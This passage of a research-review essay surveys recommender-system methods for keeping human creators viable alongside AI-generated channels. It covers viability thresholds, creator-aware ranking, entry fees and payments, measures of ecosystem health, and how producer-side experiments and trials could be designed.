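Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, turn this reasoning into a general method. Each creator c has a viability threshold ν(c), the least audience c needs in order to keep producing on the platform. Let Q(q) be the expected number of requests of type q in a period, π(q, c) the share of them that the recommender sends to creator c, and r(q, c) the value users get from that match. In the simplest version, the recommender chooses the shares π to maximise

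Σ Q(q) × π(q, c) × r(q, c), summed over all requests and creators,

on condition that every creator c who receives any requests at all gets

Σ Q(q) × π(q, c) ≥ ν(c), summed over all requests.

The sum counts only users' value, so the recommender helps creators only when users as a whole gain from it. It gives a creator either enough exposure to stay or none, because any smaller amount would be wasted on someone who is about to leave.

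A recommender can help a creator who has too few viewers by moving viewers along a chain of creators. In one of the paper's examples, three creators need two viewers each, and the third has only one. The solution with the smallest loss to viewers moves one from the second creator to the third, then replaces that viewer with one from the first. Both viewers were almost indifferent to the move, so they lose very little. Moving a viewer directly from the first creator to the third would also save the third, but that viewer would lose everything the platform had to offer.

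Mladenov and colleagues prove that if the number of requests of each type always matches its expected value, the platform can solve this problem for one period and reuse the answer forever, and no other policy gives users a higher long-run average. Finding the exact answer is computationally hard because the platform has to choose which combination of creators to keep. But adding creators one at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step, guarantees at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best possible total. Their experiments used a faster method that lacks this guarantee but did at least as well in preliminary tests.

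One simulation represented users and creators as points on a two-dimensional map of topics. User welfare could reach at most zero, when every recommendation matched users' interests exactly, so the table shows how far welfare fell below zero.

| | Rank by immediate value | With viability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall, all topics equally popular | 2.41 | 1.23 |
| Creators who stayed, all topics equally popular | 43.8 | 48.0 |
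| Shortfall, some topics popular and others niche | 5.68 | 3.40 |
| Creators who stayed, some topics popular and others niche | 34.4 | 42.0 |

Ranking by immediate value did worst when some topics were niche, because creators on those topics had small audiences and left first. The thresholds also kept more creators and raised average welfare in simulations that modeled people's tastes with real film ratings and Twitter follows.

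### A bonus on each impression

A recommender sorts items by score, so a platform would want to turn the threshold into a number that it can add to a score. A standard result about linear programs shows how. Once the platform has decided which creators to keep, the best ranking sorts them by

r(q, c) + b(c)

where b(c) is a bonus just large enough to bring creator c up to the threshold. In the example, B's bonus is 1. The eight users then score A and B equally, at 10, and the recommender breaks the tie by sending a quarter of them to B. A creator who already has enough viewers gets a bonus of zero.

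Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, reach a similar formula from a different starting point. They count creators' satisfaction as valuable in itself. Their recommender, EcoAgent, learns by trial and error to choose the recommendation with the highest

R = (1 − λ) × U + λ × (V₁ − V₀)

U is the user's expected value from now on. V₁ is the creator's expected future value if the recommender shows the item, and V₀ is that value if it doesn't. The difference is how much the creator gains from the impression. That gain has weight λ, between 0 and 1, and U has weight 1 − λ. With λ at 0.2, a user who prefers A to B by one point would see B if B would gain over four points more from the impression than A would.

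Using the lift greatly reduces computation. In principle, one recommendation affects every creator on the platform, because all the others miss out. But if missing out affects a creator the same way no matter who was chosen instead, maximising the lift of the chosen creator gives the same result as maximising the sum of all creators' values. The recommender can't observe what would have happened without the impression, so EcoAgent estimates it with a neural network trained on creators' histories.

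Zhan and colleagues tested EcoAgent only in simulation, with 50 users and 10 creators over 20 rounds. Creators became more satisfied as they got more recommendations and better responses, and left if their satisfaction fell below a threshold. EcoAgent favoured struggling creators when extra attention added less satisfaction for creators who already had more of it. If satisfaction is the natural logarithm of attention, for example, one more unit adds about 0.095 for a creator with 10 units and 0.01 for one with 100. With λ up to about 0.6, creators gained and users lost little, and at some settings users gained too. With λ close to 1, users lost noticeably.

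The result depended on that assumption. When every creator's satisfaction grew linearly, the lift was the same for all creators and EcoAgent made no difference. In another test, where one group's satisfaction grew faster than the other's, EcoAgent favoured the faster group. Total satisfaction rose, but fewer creators stayed. Zhan and colleagues suggest measuring the lift in a creator's chance of staying instead, which would bring their formula closer to the viability threshold.

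### When users can leave too

In both of these models, users stay however poor their recommendations are. Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, drop that assumption. Each user and each creator has a list of numbers describing tastes or content, and the match value m(i, j) measures how well user i's list fits creator j's. The recommender chooses which users see which creators so as to maximise the sum of m(i, j) over all the matches it makes, under these conditions:

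- no match has a value below e, the least that users will accept
- every creator who stays has at least a viewers
- every user who stays gets exactly K creators.

In the paper's first example, six users each see one creator, and each creator needs three viewers to stay. Two users like only the first creator, three like only the second, and the sixth likes both but prefers the second. Sending everyone to their favourite gives a total of about 5.87 in the first round. The first creator then leaves, her two fans leave too, and the total settles at 3.87. Sending the sixth user to the first creator instead gives 5.5 in every round.

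Losses like this can spread. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite research on the streaming site Twitch, which found that when a star left, viewing and new content in related categories fell, and smaller creators of similar content made less effort. In another of their examples, creators and users are spaced along a line of tastes. Under ranking by favourites, one creator leaves, then one user, then the next creator, until only two of each remain, although a different matching would have kept everyone. They prove that ranking by favourites can empty a platform even when some matching would satisfy everybody.

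This happens with random tastes as well as in carefully built examples. If the number of users stays the same while the number of creators grows without limit, the expected long-run result of ranking by favourites falls to zero relative to the best matching, because each creator's audience becomes too small to reach the threshold. A flood of AI channels could shrink human creators' audiences in a similar way. In the model, however, the new creators have the same threshold as everyone else and leave as well, whereas AI channels that are cheap to run would stay and keep drawing viewers away.

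Finding the best matching is much harder when both sides can leave. Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, unless a famous conjecture in computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. The guarantee of 37% therefore no longer holds. They offer two practical methods:

- The first forms groups of users and creators with similar tastes and matches people within each group. It has a guarantee if every user has enough similar users and creators nearby, but a weak one. With three taste dimensions and e at 0.5, it promises about 2% of the best result.
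- The second starts with the creator who has the fewest potential viewers, fills that audience first, and then moves on to the next. It has no guarantee but performed well in simulations where ranking by favourites did badly.

The second method's order also makes sense for a real feed, because a creator with a narrow potential audience can't replace a lost viewer the way a popular creator can.

### Human creators and AI channels

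If B in the first example were an AI channel that cost nothing to run, its threshold would be zero. It would stay on the platform even with four viewers, the total would be 120 in every round, and B would get no bonus. Extra exposure goes only to creators who would otherwise stop, who are mostly people whose work takes time or money. The platform doesn't need an AI detector, and creators gain nothing by hiding their use of AI. The historian with a synthetic voice would have a high threshold because the research takes weeks.

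AI channels have thresholds above zero, though. Suppose a platform pays $2 per thousand views. An operator who spends $50 a month on AI subscriptions needs 25,000 views to cover them, while a film-maker who needs $900 a month to justify the hours needs 450,000. If both fall short and users would miss both, the recommender helps both. The film-maker benefits more often only because her threshold is higher. An operator who could earn more with a different channel will quit even if the current one covers its subscriptions.

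The smallest audience that will keep people uploading AI-generated content probably varies by platform. Tidal kept receiving large numbers of fully AI-generated recordings after it stopped paying for them, though hardly anyone played them. This suggests that uploaders need very little audience, but new uploaders may have been replacing those who gave up, and many tracks may have reached Tidal only because distributors send them to several services at once.

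Hobbyists, by contrast, may keep posting with hardly any viewers, so the recommender would give them no help even if AI pictures took most of their audience. The less productive half of Pixiv's illustrators, for example, did not cut back after the AI launch, unlike the most productive. Help based on thresholds would therefore go mainly to professionals and other heavy producers. That makes sense if the aim is to keep valued work coming, but it doesn't give every human creator a fair share of attention.

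The protection also depends on how good the AI alternative is. Suppose the example also has a free AI channel, C, which B's four fans value at 8 and the other eight users don't care for. If B leaves, the four switch to C and the total is 8 × 10 + 4 × 8 = 112, which is less than 118, so the recommender still supports B. If the four valued C above 9.5, the total without B would exceed 118 and the recommender would stop supporting B, even though its fans would still prefer B. An objective that counts only users' value gives no weight to the arguments about culture or training data, because those concern people other than the viewer. A platform or lawmaker who accepts those arguments would have to add a term for them.

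The lift formula could even favour AI channels if the platform measures a creator's value by uploads. An AI operator who responds to every thousand extra views with ten more videos has a larger lift than a painter who responds with one more picture a year, so the recommender would send more exposure to the AI operator. Measuring the lift in a creator's chance of staying avoids this, since an AI channel that would stay anyway has no lift.

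### Paying creators instead of changing the ranking

In the example, the platform could also keep B by paying it the equivalent of two viewers' revenue each round. Every user would see their favourite, at the platform's expense, and the total would be 120. But this works only for creators who want income more than an audience.

Chaimanowong proposes an extra payment of this kind for high-value work. Every item whose revenue passes a set level earns the same bonus, whether or not AI made it.

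The simplest case in the paper has two styles of picture, each the favourite of half the audience. The table applies its formulas to a generator that produces the first style 90% of the time. For the creators in this example, making a picture by hand costs as much as a picture earns when supply matches demand. The bonus is 32% of that amount and goes to every picture that earns at least 1.58 times that amount.

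| | No bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Creators working by hand | 5% | 11% |
| Share of pictures in the neglected style (half the audience wants it) | 14% | 20% |
| Engagement, compared with a perfect match of supply to demand | 92% | 95% |

The bonus more than doubles the number of people who work by hand, but about 44% of the money goes to AI-generated pictures in the neglected style. The bonus also loses the platform money. If the platform keeps 45% of revenue, it pays out nearly $3 for every extra $1 it takes in. In this example, even a small bonus would pay for itself only if the platform kept more than about 64%, while Chaimanowong puts typical commissions at 30% to 45%. In the model, a larger bonus always raises the platform's revenue but can still lower its profit.

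Chaimanowong also proves that some AI-generated content always remains. If the generator serves every taste well enough, only a large bonus stops everyone from using it. In the two-style case, the generator reaches this point once the neglected style makes up more than about 14% of its output.

Chaimanowong assumes that AI users can't choose what the AI makes. To defend this, Chaimanowong limits the model to one narrow subject, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, where steering the generator further would take effort. The assumption is plausible only for small differences, such as posture or mood.

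### Entry fees

A platform could also charge creators to take part. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) models a fee that the platform adds to the reward pool. In one example, three creators compete, and the top two each get half of the pool. Making perfect content costs as much as the whole pool. If each creator pays a fee equal to half the pool, the platform can give the best one a much larger prize. The expected quality of the best item rises from 0.45 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while average quality stays at one-third.

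Zhu and colleagues also simulated 30 creators with different costs who share rewards in proportion to quality. Any fee lowered the total quality of all items, because some creators left. A moderate fee raised measures that give more weight to the best items, but a high fee drove out so many creators that those measures fell too.

Fees do not necessarily protect human creators. In the model, creators who need to spend more to reach any given quality leave first. If AI makes the same quality cheaper, people working by hand leave before AI users do. Proportional rewards cause a related problem even without a fee. Who can enter the market depends on how cheaply each creator can make content of very low quality. If enough producers can do so very cheaply, a creator who has to spend more to make such content produces nothing.

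Each creator in the model makes one item, so the model leaves out the main advantage of an upload fee, which is that mass producers pay more. At 10 cents an upload, an account posting 200 videos a day would pay $20 a day, while someone posting once a week would pay 10 cents a week. But even a small fee raises the viability threshold of everyone who doesn't win back more than they paid. For a human creator close to quitting, the fee has the opposite effect to a ranking bonus.

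### Creator-side ranking in practice

None of the three teams tested its ranking method on a live platform, so the gains they report are simulated. Huttenlocher and colleagues describe the recommenders of Facebook and X as entirely user-centric, relying on descriptions the companies published in 2021 and 2023. The formula X published more recently has no term for whether the author will keep posting. X's penalty for repeated posts by one author spreads exposure among more people, but it doesn't take into account how many followers the next author in line has or whether they are about to quit.

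One obstacle is that a platform learns within seconds that a viewer has skipped a video, but may need months to learn that the person who made it has given up making them. De Pasquale and colleagues report that sparse data and delayed feedback make any long-term outcome difficult to optimise for. They describe reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind EcoAgent, as largely experimental in recommendation and not yet widely deployed. Some newer systems in industrial use, such as OneRec-Think, do learn from a reward signal, so engineers could add a creator term to that signal.

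A bonus per creator would be easier to introduce than a full matching. The platform could raise b(c) a little each day while a creator is behind the threshold and lower it when the creator is ahead. Mladenov and colleagues point to methods from advertising auctions that adjust matches as requests arrive. De Pasquale and colleagues recommend judging fairness to creators over a period rather than at each recommendation. Creator B doesn't need six viewers every minute, so the recommender can wait until B's latest item is almost as good for a user as the best alternative. The platform would still need to estimate each creator's threshold, which depends on how the creator's output responds to attention.

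### Do users get worse items?

Some users get worse recommendations, at least for a while. In the example, two of the eight users who prefer A get a 9 instead of a 10 in each round. If the recommender rotates which two, each of the eight sees B once in four rounds and loses 2.5% on average. B's survival benefits only the four users who love B. In the simulations by Mladenov and colleagues, too, the losses fell on some of the users whom the recommender had been serving best.

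Maximising the total can also ask too much of one person. In another of the paper's examples, a creator needs ten viewers and has nine. Moving one more user there raises everyone's combined value by a tiny amount, ε, but costs that user 8ε. Mladenov and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the objective:

total value − λ × (the largest loss of any single user)

Here λ is the weight the platform gives to the worst-off user. In this example, the help raises the largest loss from ε to 8ε, so the recommender stops helping once λ is above one-seventh.

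Users lose less from a recommender's support for creators when the feed shows many items. If each further item in a session matters less to the user than the one before, the recommender can put the supported creator in fifth place, where a slightly weaker match hardly matters. In the simulations, when users valued every item in a session equally, the largest loss was 60% of average welfare, and 34 creators stayed. When each item counted a tenth as much as the one before, the largest loss was 40%, and 47 creators stayed. These losses look large because they are measured against a recommender built entirely around a single user.

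The gap between a 9 and a 10 is also a prediction, and real scores have errors. All three models of ranking either assume that the platform knows users' tastes exactly or were tested in a simple simulation. If the scores are off by a point in either direction, some of the users sent to B will actually prefer B.

### Who decides which creators to save?

A platform can support only a limited number of creators. If one million users each see 50 items a day, the platform has 50 million daily impressions to give. If each creator needs 10,000 a day to stay, the platform can support at most 5,000 creators. Impressions that go to AI channels come out of the same 50 million, so a large amount of popular AI content reduces the number of human creators the platform can keep, even with the best possible matching.

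Ranking by immediate response also decides which creators survive, but nobody has to justify the result. With an explicit objective, the platform can at least give a reason for each choice. In the example, it supports B because the four fans would lose a lot without B. If they valued A above 9.5 instead of at 2, the total without B would exceed 118, and the recommender would stop supporting B.

The choice depends on accurate estimates of how many viewers each creator needs. If the platform sends B six viewers but B needs seven, users are served less well and still lose B. Mladenov and colleagues suggest setting thresholds somewhat too high as a safety margin. If A can manage with five viewers, sending seven to B gives a total of 117 and guards against a fall to 88. In the long run, this is worth doing if the chance that B needs a seventh viewer is more than about one in thirty.

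Creators could also exploit the system. Even if B would stay with four viewers, B could post less whenever the audience dropped to five, and the recommender would learn to send six. Mladenov and colleagues leave such strategic behaviour to future research. A platform could set one published threshold for each category of work, which would make bargaining harder and favouritism easier to spot. But it would give too little help to creators whose work is unusually expensive to make, and would help AI channels that don't need it.

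## How could the health of a creator ecosystem be measured?

To support creators near their viability thresholds, a platform has to measure how its creators are doing and how much more they produce when they get more exposure. Five measures cover most of the first question, but each can improve while the ecosystem gets worse. Randomised experiments give a rough answer to the second, and the effect is small. In one of the largest, giving small creators nearly four times as much exposure raised their uploads by only 6%.

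### Five measures

Creator-ecosystem health is a platform's ability to keep attracting and sustaining creators whose work its users value. The numbers in the table are examples, and a platform would have to set its own.

| Measure | One way to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Creators above the viability threshold | People whose audience or income last month passed the threshold for their kind of work |
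| Survival of new creators | Share of people who first posted in a given month and still post six months later |
| Time to a first audience | Median days from a first upload to 1,000 views by people who don't follow the creator |
| Concentration of exposure | Effective number of creators, explained below |
| Variety of content | Effective number of topics among the items people watch |

The list leaves out the number of active accounts, which is easy to collect but can be inflated by mass account creation. Suppose 1,000 people run one account each. Over a year, 200 of them quit, while ten new operators open 50 accounts each and fill them with generated videos. The number of accounts rises from 1,000 to 1,300, while the number of people falls to 810. A platform can use payment details to count people instead of accounts, but only among those who earn money.

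Counting only creators above a viability threshold excludes accounts that nobody watches. But AI channels need very little to stay viable, so all 500 new accounts might still be counted. The count also rises if the platform lowers its estimate of what creators need.

The survival rate, meaning the share of newcomers who keep posting, depends on who joins. If 300 of 1,000 newcomers are still posting after six months, the rate is 30%. If starting out then becomes so discouraging that only 500 people try and 200 of them stay, the rate rises to 40%, although the platform has kept a third fewer new creators. The platform should therefore publish the number who stayed as well as the rate.

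Time to a first audience is misleading if it is measured only for newcomers who find one. Suppose 60 of 100 newcomers reach 1,000 views, in a median of 20 days. The recommender then starts dropping slow starters sooner, so only 30 reach 1,000 views, in a median of eight days. The median has improved because it leaves out the 30 newcomers who no longer reach 1,000 views. A median over all 100 avoids this because it measures how long it takes for 50 of them to reach 1,000 views, and in the second case only 30 do.

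### Concentration of exposure

If s₁, s₂ and so on are creators' shares of all exposure, the effective number of creators is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … )

If three creators receive 50%, 25% and 25% of exposure, the squared shares sum to 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, and N is 1/0.375, or about 2.7. Exposure is as concentrated as if 2.7 creators shared it equally. The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from the stock-image study, with shares written as fractions.

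Splitting accounts also inflates this measure. If the creator with 50% of the views moves half of the videos to a second account, four accounts have 25% each and N rises to 4, though the same three people get the same views.

N is also a poor measure of how small creators are doing. Suppose ten stars have 5% of exposure each, and 1,000 small creators divide the other half equally. N is 39.6. If 500 of the small creators leave and the other 500 split their views equally, N falls only to 39.2. Concentration can also rise without AI-generated content. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how creators who get early engagement are promoted more, which brings them more engagement.

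### Variety of content

The same formula measures variety when applied to topic shares. Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, calculated the sum of squared topic shares for individual creators on a large Asian short-video app. Creators with fewer than 1,000 followers averaged 0.10 and the rest averaged 0.15, and the researchers concluded that small creators make more varied work.

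That conclusion is doubtful. A creator who posts n videos can't score below 1/n, so an average of 0.10 would require about ten videos per creator, all on different topics, within the seven days of data. In a two-week experiment on the same app, 81% of small creators posted nothing. The calculation may have given creators without videos a score of zero, which counts as perfect variety.

Scoring each creator separately also doesn't measure the variety of the whole ecosystem. A hundred specialists who each cover a different subject have the worst possible individual scores, but together they offer plenty of variety. Topic counts also don't measure similarity within a topic, such as the clustering of AI images around similar characteristics on the stock marketplace.

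More output can come with less variety. *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Reddit's Gold Award to posts by 905 randomly chosen users over two months. The recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, but they repeated more of what they had done before.

### Correcting the AI share

A platform that wants these figures for human creators alone has to know how much of its content is AI-generated. The share its detector flags is a biased estimate, but the platform can correct it if it knows the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI items it flags) and specificity (the share of human items it does not flag).

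true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detector flags 10% of items, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the true share is 0.09 / 0.94, or about 9.6%. The false positives and missed items nearly cancel out in this case. If the specificity were 95% instead, the true share would be only 5.6%.

An exclusion rule makes the correction more important because it rewards evasion. If the detector's sensitivity fell from 95% to 50% while the true share of AI uploads stayed at 9.6%, the flagged share would drop from 10% to 5.7%, and the rule would seem to have cut AI uploads by almost half. The platform therefore has to remeasure the detector's error rates every few months, on a random sample of items whose origin it establishes by other means, such as drafts or raw footage. To correct AI's share of exposure, it should weight that sample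 by views, since the detector may do better or worse on popular items. The supply figure in the supply-to-preference index for the Chinese video channel also needs to be corrected for detector error.

### How much more do creators produce when they get more attention?

*Feedback Shaping* (2021), a study of LinkedIn, uses "feedback sensitivity" to mean the extra content a creator makes for each extra unit of feedback. A platform needs to estimate this if its recommender's objective rewards a creator's gain from an impression. It can't use past data for the estimate, because good creators both post more and attract more attention. Instead, it has to randomly vary how much attention creators get and measure how they respond.

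Several experiments have changed how much exposure some creators get. In *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed the posts of a random 2% of producers on Facebook to more of their followers. Hu and colleagues analysed an experiment from spring 2022 in which a short-video app raised the ranking weight of about 480,000 small creators for two weeks. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by a team at Snap on a large short-video platform, in which some creators lost part of their audience for new posts.

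| Platform | Change in attention | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Likes +26%, comments +9% | Posts +0.19% |
| Asian short-video app | Exposure +266% | Uploads +5.9% |
| Platform in the Snap tests, larger group | View time on new posts −32% | Submissions −2.4% |
| Platform in the Snap tests, smaller group | View time on new posts −46% | Submissions −3.6% |

The effects on the two video platforms are similar when the changes are put on a common scale. Doubling exposure corresponds to about 3% more uploads on the first, and halving it corresponds to about 4% fewer on the second. On Facebook, the response to likes was several times weaker.

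Other experiments found effects ranging from very small to large. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) reports that moving attention from popular members to less popular ones made people 0.3% more likely to post, a result that could easily be chance (p = 0.09). In *Paying Attention* (2023), Srinivasan added AI-generated comments to Reddit users' posts. Three extra comments led to 15% more posts, according to Munger's *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*. A reply that seems to come from a person may matter more to a writer than a higher view count. Munger regards such numbers as "essentially meaningless" because a post is not a stable unit and platforms change too fast. But the two video platforms gave similar results in studies published years apart, which suggests that he is too pessimistic about measuring the rough size of the effect, though this is evidence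 from only two platforms.

Averages also hide large differences between creators. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analysed a Twitter experiment from September 2021 with 4.9 million users. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of a third of them by 16. The boosted users' average number of likes, replies and reposts rose from 269 to 724, but the median stayed at 8, so the boost did almost nothing for the typical user. Afterwards, boosted users spent about six minutes (1%) more on Twitter over two weeks.

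The researchers estimate that one extra like, reply or repost adds 0.14 minutes for the average user and 2.4 minutes for the most responsive 1%. Multiplying 0.14 by the 456 extra reactions per boosted user gives 64 minutes, ten times the increase that Twitter saw. One likely reason is that most of the extra reactions went to a few popular accounts whose owners hardly respond to one more reaction. A platform that multiplies the average response by the total extra attention can badly overestimate the effect of a boost.

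Hu and colleagues report that the more popular of their small creators responded more strongly. These creators added more videos than the rest, but they had been posting about 13 times as many. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, their uploads rose by about 3%, against 6% for the rest. Whether a bonus should go to the more popular group depends on whether the platform wants more videos or more people who keep posting.

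The experiments on LinkedIn, Facebook, Twitter and the Asian app all predate the spread of generative AI, so they can't show how strongly creators who use AI respond to exposure. The newer Snap figures give a single average for all creators. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how many people give up for good, which is what a viability threshold is about.

### Why user-side tests miss creators

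Platforms usually test a new ranking by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. In December 2022, the app that Hu and colleagues studied hid half of small creators' videos from 4.5 million viewers for ten days. Those viewers watched 0.33% more than the control group. A platform that judged the change by this result alone would cut small creators' exposure permanently.

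The test could not show how creators would respond to having their videos hidden. Other viewers still saw the videos, so each creator lost only a small part of the audience and had little reason to stop making them. If some had stopped, both groups of viewers would have lost those creators' videos, so the comparison would not have changed.

Randomising creators instead causes another problem, because creators compete for the same places in the feed. Suppose 100 creators get 100 views each, and a platform boosts half of them. The boosted ones rise to 120 views and the others fall to 80, so the boost seems to raise views by 50%. If the platform boosts everyone, the feed returns to its original order and nobody gains. Twitter limited this distortion by boosting only about 0.8% of its active users, so the others lost very little.

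### Paired rankings

A paired ranking reduces the competition problem. For each viewer, the system ranks all the items twice, under the old rule and under the new one. It then places treated creators' work according to the new ranking and everyone else's according to the old one. Suppose a human-made song ranks 12th now and would rank 8th if the recommender excluded AI tracks. If its singer is in the treated group, the viewer sees it in 8th place.

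In producer-side experiments, two items are sometimes assigned the same place in a ranking. Wang and Ba (2023), in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems*, describe a Facebook design that makes such conflicts rare by testing only about 1% of producers, which leaves smaller platforms with too little data. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, allow larger groups and choose between conflicting items at random. Wang and Ba object that an equal chance puts the smaller group at a disadvantage, so they give its items a higher chance of being chosen.

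They also show that reserving alternate places for treated and untreated creators, a simpler method, fails because it reorders the feed even when the two rankings are identical. In their example, an item that both rankings put fifth ends up second.

A paired ranking can show how creators respond to the exposure a new rule would give them. It can't show how much viewers would like a feed ranked under that rule, because no viewer sees one. Because the creators don't know they are in a test, it also can't capture their reactions to the policy itself, which mattered a great deal on Lofter.

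### Separate markets

A platform can also divide both viewers and creators into groups, so that each group of viewers sees only one group of creators. Each part then works like a small platform with its own rule, but the division itself reduces engagement with new posts. Shen and colleagues applied the same ranking everywhere and changed only how many creators each group of viewers could see. Viewers who could see 10% of creators spent 12% less time on new posts than viewers who could see 70%, and finished 19% fewer of them.

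They explain the loss with a simple model in which a viewer gets the best match among the available items. If very good matches are rare but much better than ordinary ones, keeping a share p of the items reduces the value of the best match by about

1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that exceptional matches matter more. The size of the platform drops out of the formula, so a huge platform suffers as much as a large one. With the α of 14.9 that the team estimated for view time, limiting the loss to 5% takes 47% of all creators and viewers in each group. That leaves room for only one such experiment at a time.

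Both groups in a real trial have this loss, so most of it cancels out in the comparison. It may not cancel out if the tested rule also removes items. In a group with only 2% of creators, view time fell by 30%, compared with the 21% the model predicted, so excluding AI videos from a pool that small could look worse for viewers than it would be on the full platform. Shen and colleagues recommend using natural clusters of creators and viewers where they exist, since these keep their full catalogue.

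### Simulations and open platforms

In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated video app in which engineers can change the recommendation policy and leave everything else alone. Simulated users have tastes that drift with what they watch, and a few of them make most of the videos. Researchers can use such a model to compare many policies over long periods without harming anyone. But they have to specify how creators behave, so they can't use it to learn how many real people would quit after losing a third of their audience.

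Independent researchers can run experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build feeds. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues explain how in *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026). A team could randomly give volunteers a feed with or without AI-generated posts and see which they prefer. But the volunteers would be too small a part of any creator's audience to change what creators do.

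### A trial of an exclusion rule

The best test of a rule like Snapchat's would randomise whole markets, such as language communities whose members mostly watch one another's videos. Suppose a platform has 60 of these. It could sort them into 20 groups of three with similar size and AI share, and assign the three markets in each group at random to

- the present ranking
- a limit on uploads per account, whoever or whatever made them
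- the same limit, plus exclusion of fully AI-generated videos from recommendations.

The middle option separates the effect of an origin rule from the effect of removing bulk uploads. In markets that keep the present ranking, the platform could run a paired-ranking test that gives 1% of human creators the exposure they would have without AI videos. If creators respond more strongly in markets with the actual rule, that would suggest the policy's message also matters.

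Each option needs its own copy of the recommender, trained only on data from that option's markets. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign that changed at most one in 400 recommended videos but raised total use by about 2%, partly because the recommender adapted to it. A shared model would carry such adaptations from one market to another.

The main outcome should be the share of established human creators who still post a year later, because upload counts vary too much between creators. If AI-generated videos take 20% of views, excluding them raises human exposure by at most 25%, and the experiments above imply that this would increase uploads by about 1%. With the variation that Hu and colleagues found, a two-week test would need about 11 million creators to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Detecting a 1% change in the share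 still posting, from 60% to 60.6%, would take about 210,000 creators. Both figures assume that the platform randomises individuals, and a trial that randomises markets would need more.

Before the trial starts, the platform should use creators' earlier work to decide who counts as an established human creator, because the rule itself will change who admits to using AI. It should also track creators' income, the survival of newcomers, how many people the detector excludes by mistake, how long viewers stay, and how satisfied they say they are.

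Tests need to run for at least about three months to capture most of viewers' reactions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience from 15 online platforms, reports that a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily use. If the remaining gap keeps halving each month, a two-week test captures 28% of the effect and a three-month test captures 88%. The effects of changes to content quality can even reverse direction. When YouTube lowered the rank of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

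Creators' departures take longer to show up, so the trial should run for a year, after three months of measurement under the old rules. The platform should stop it early only if viewers are still leaving in unusual numbers after the third month, because an earlier loss could be temporary, like the one YouTube saw.
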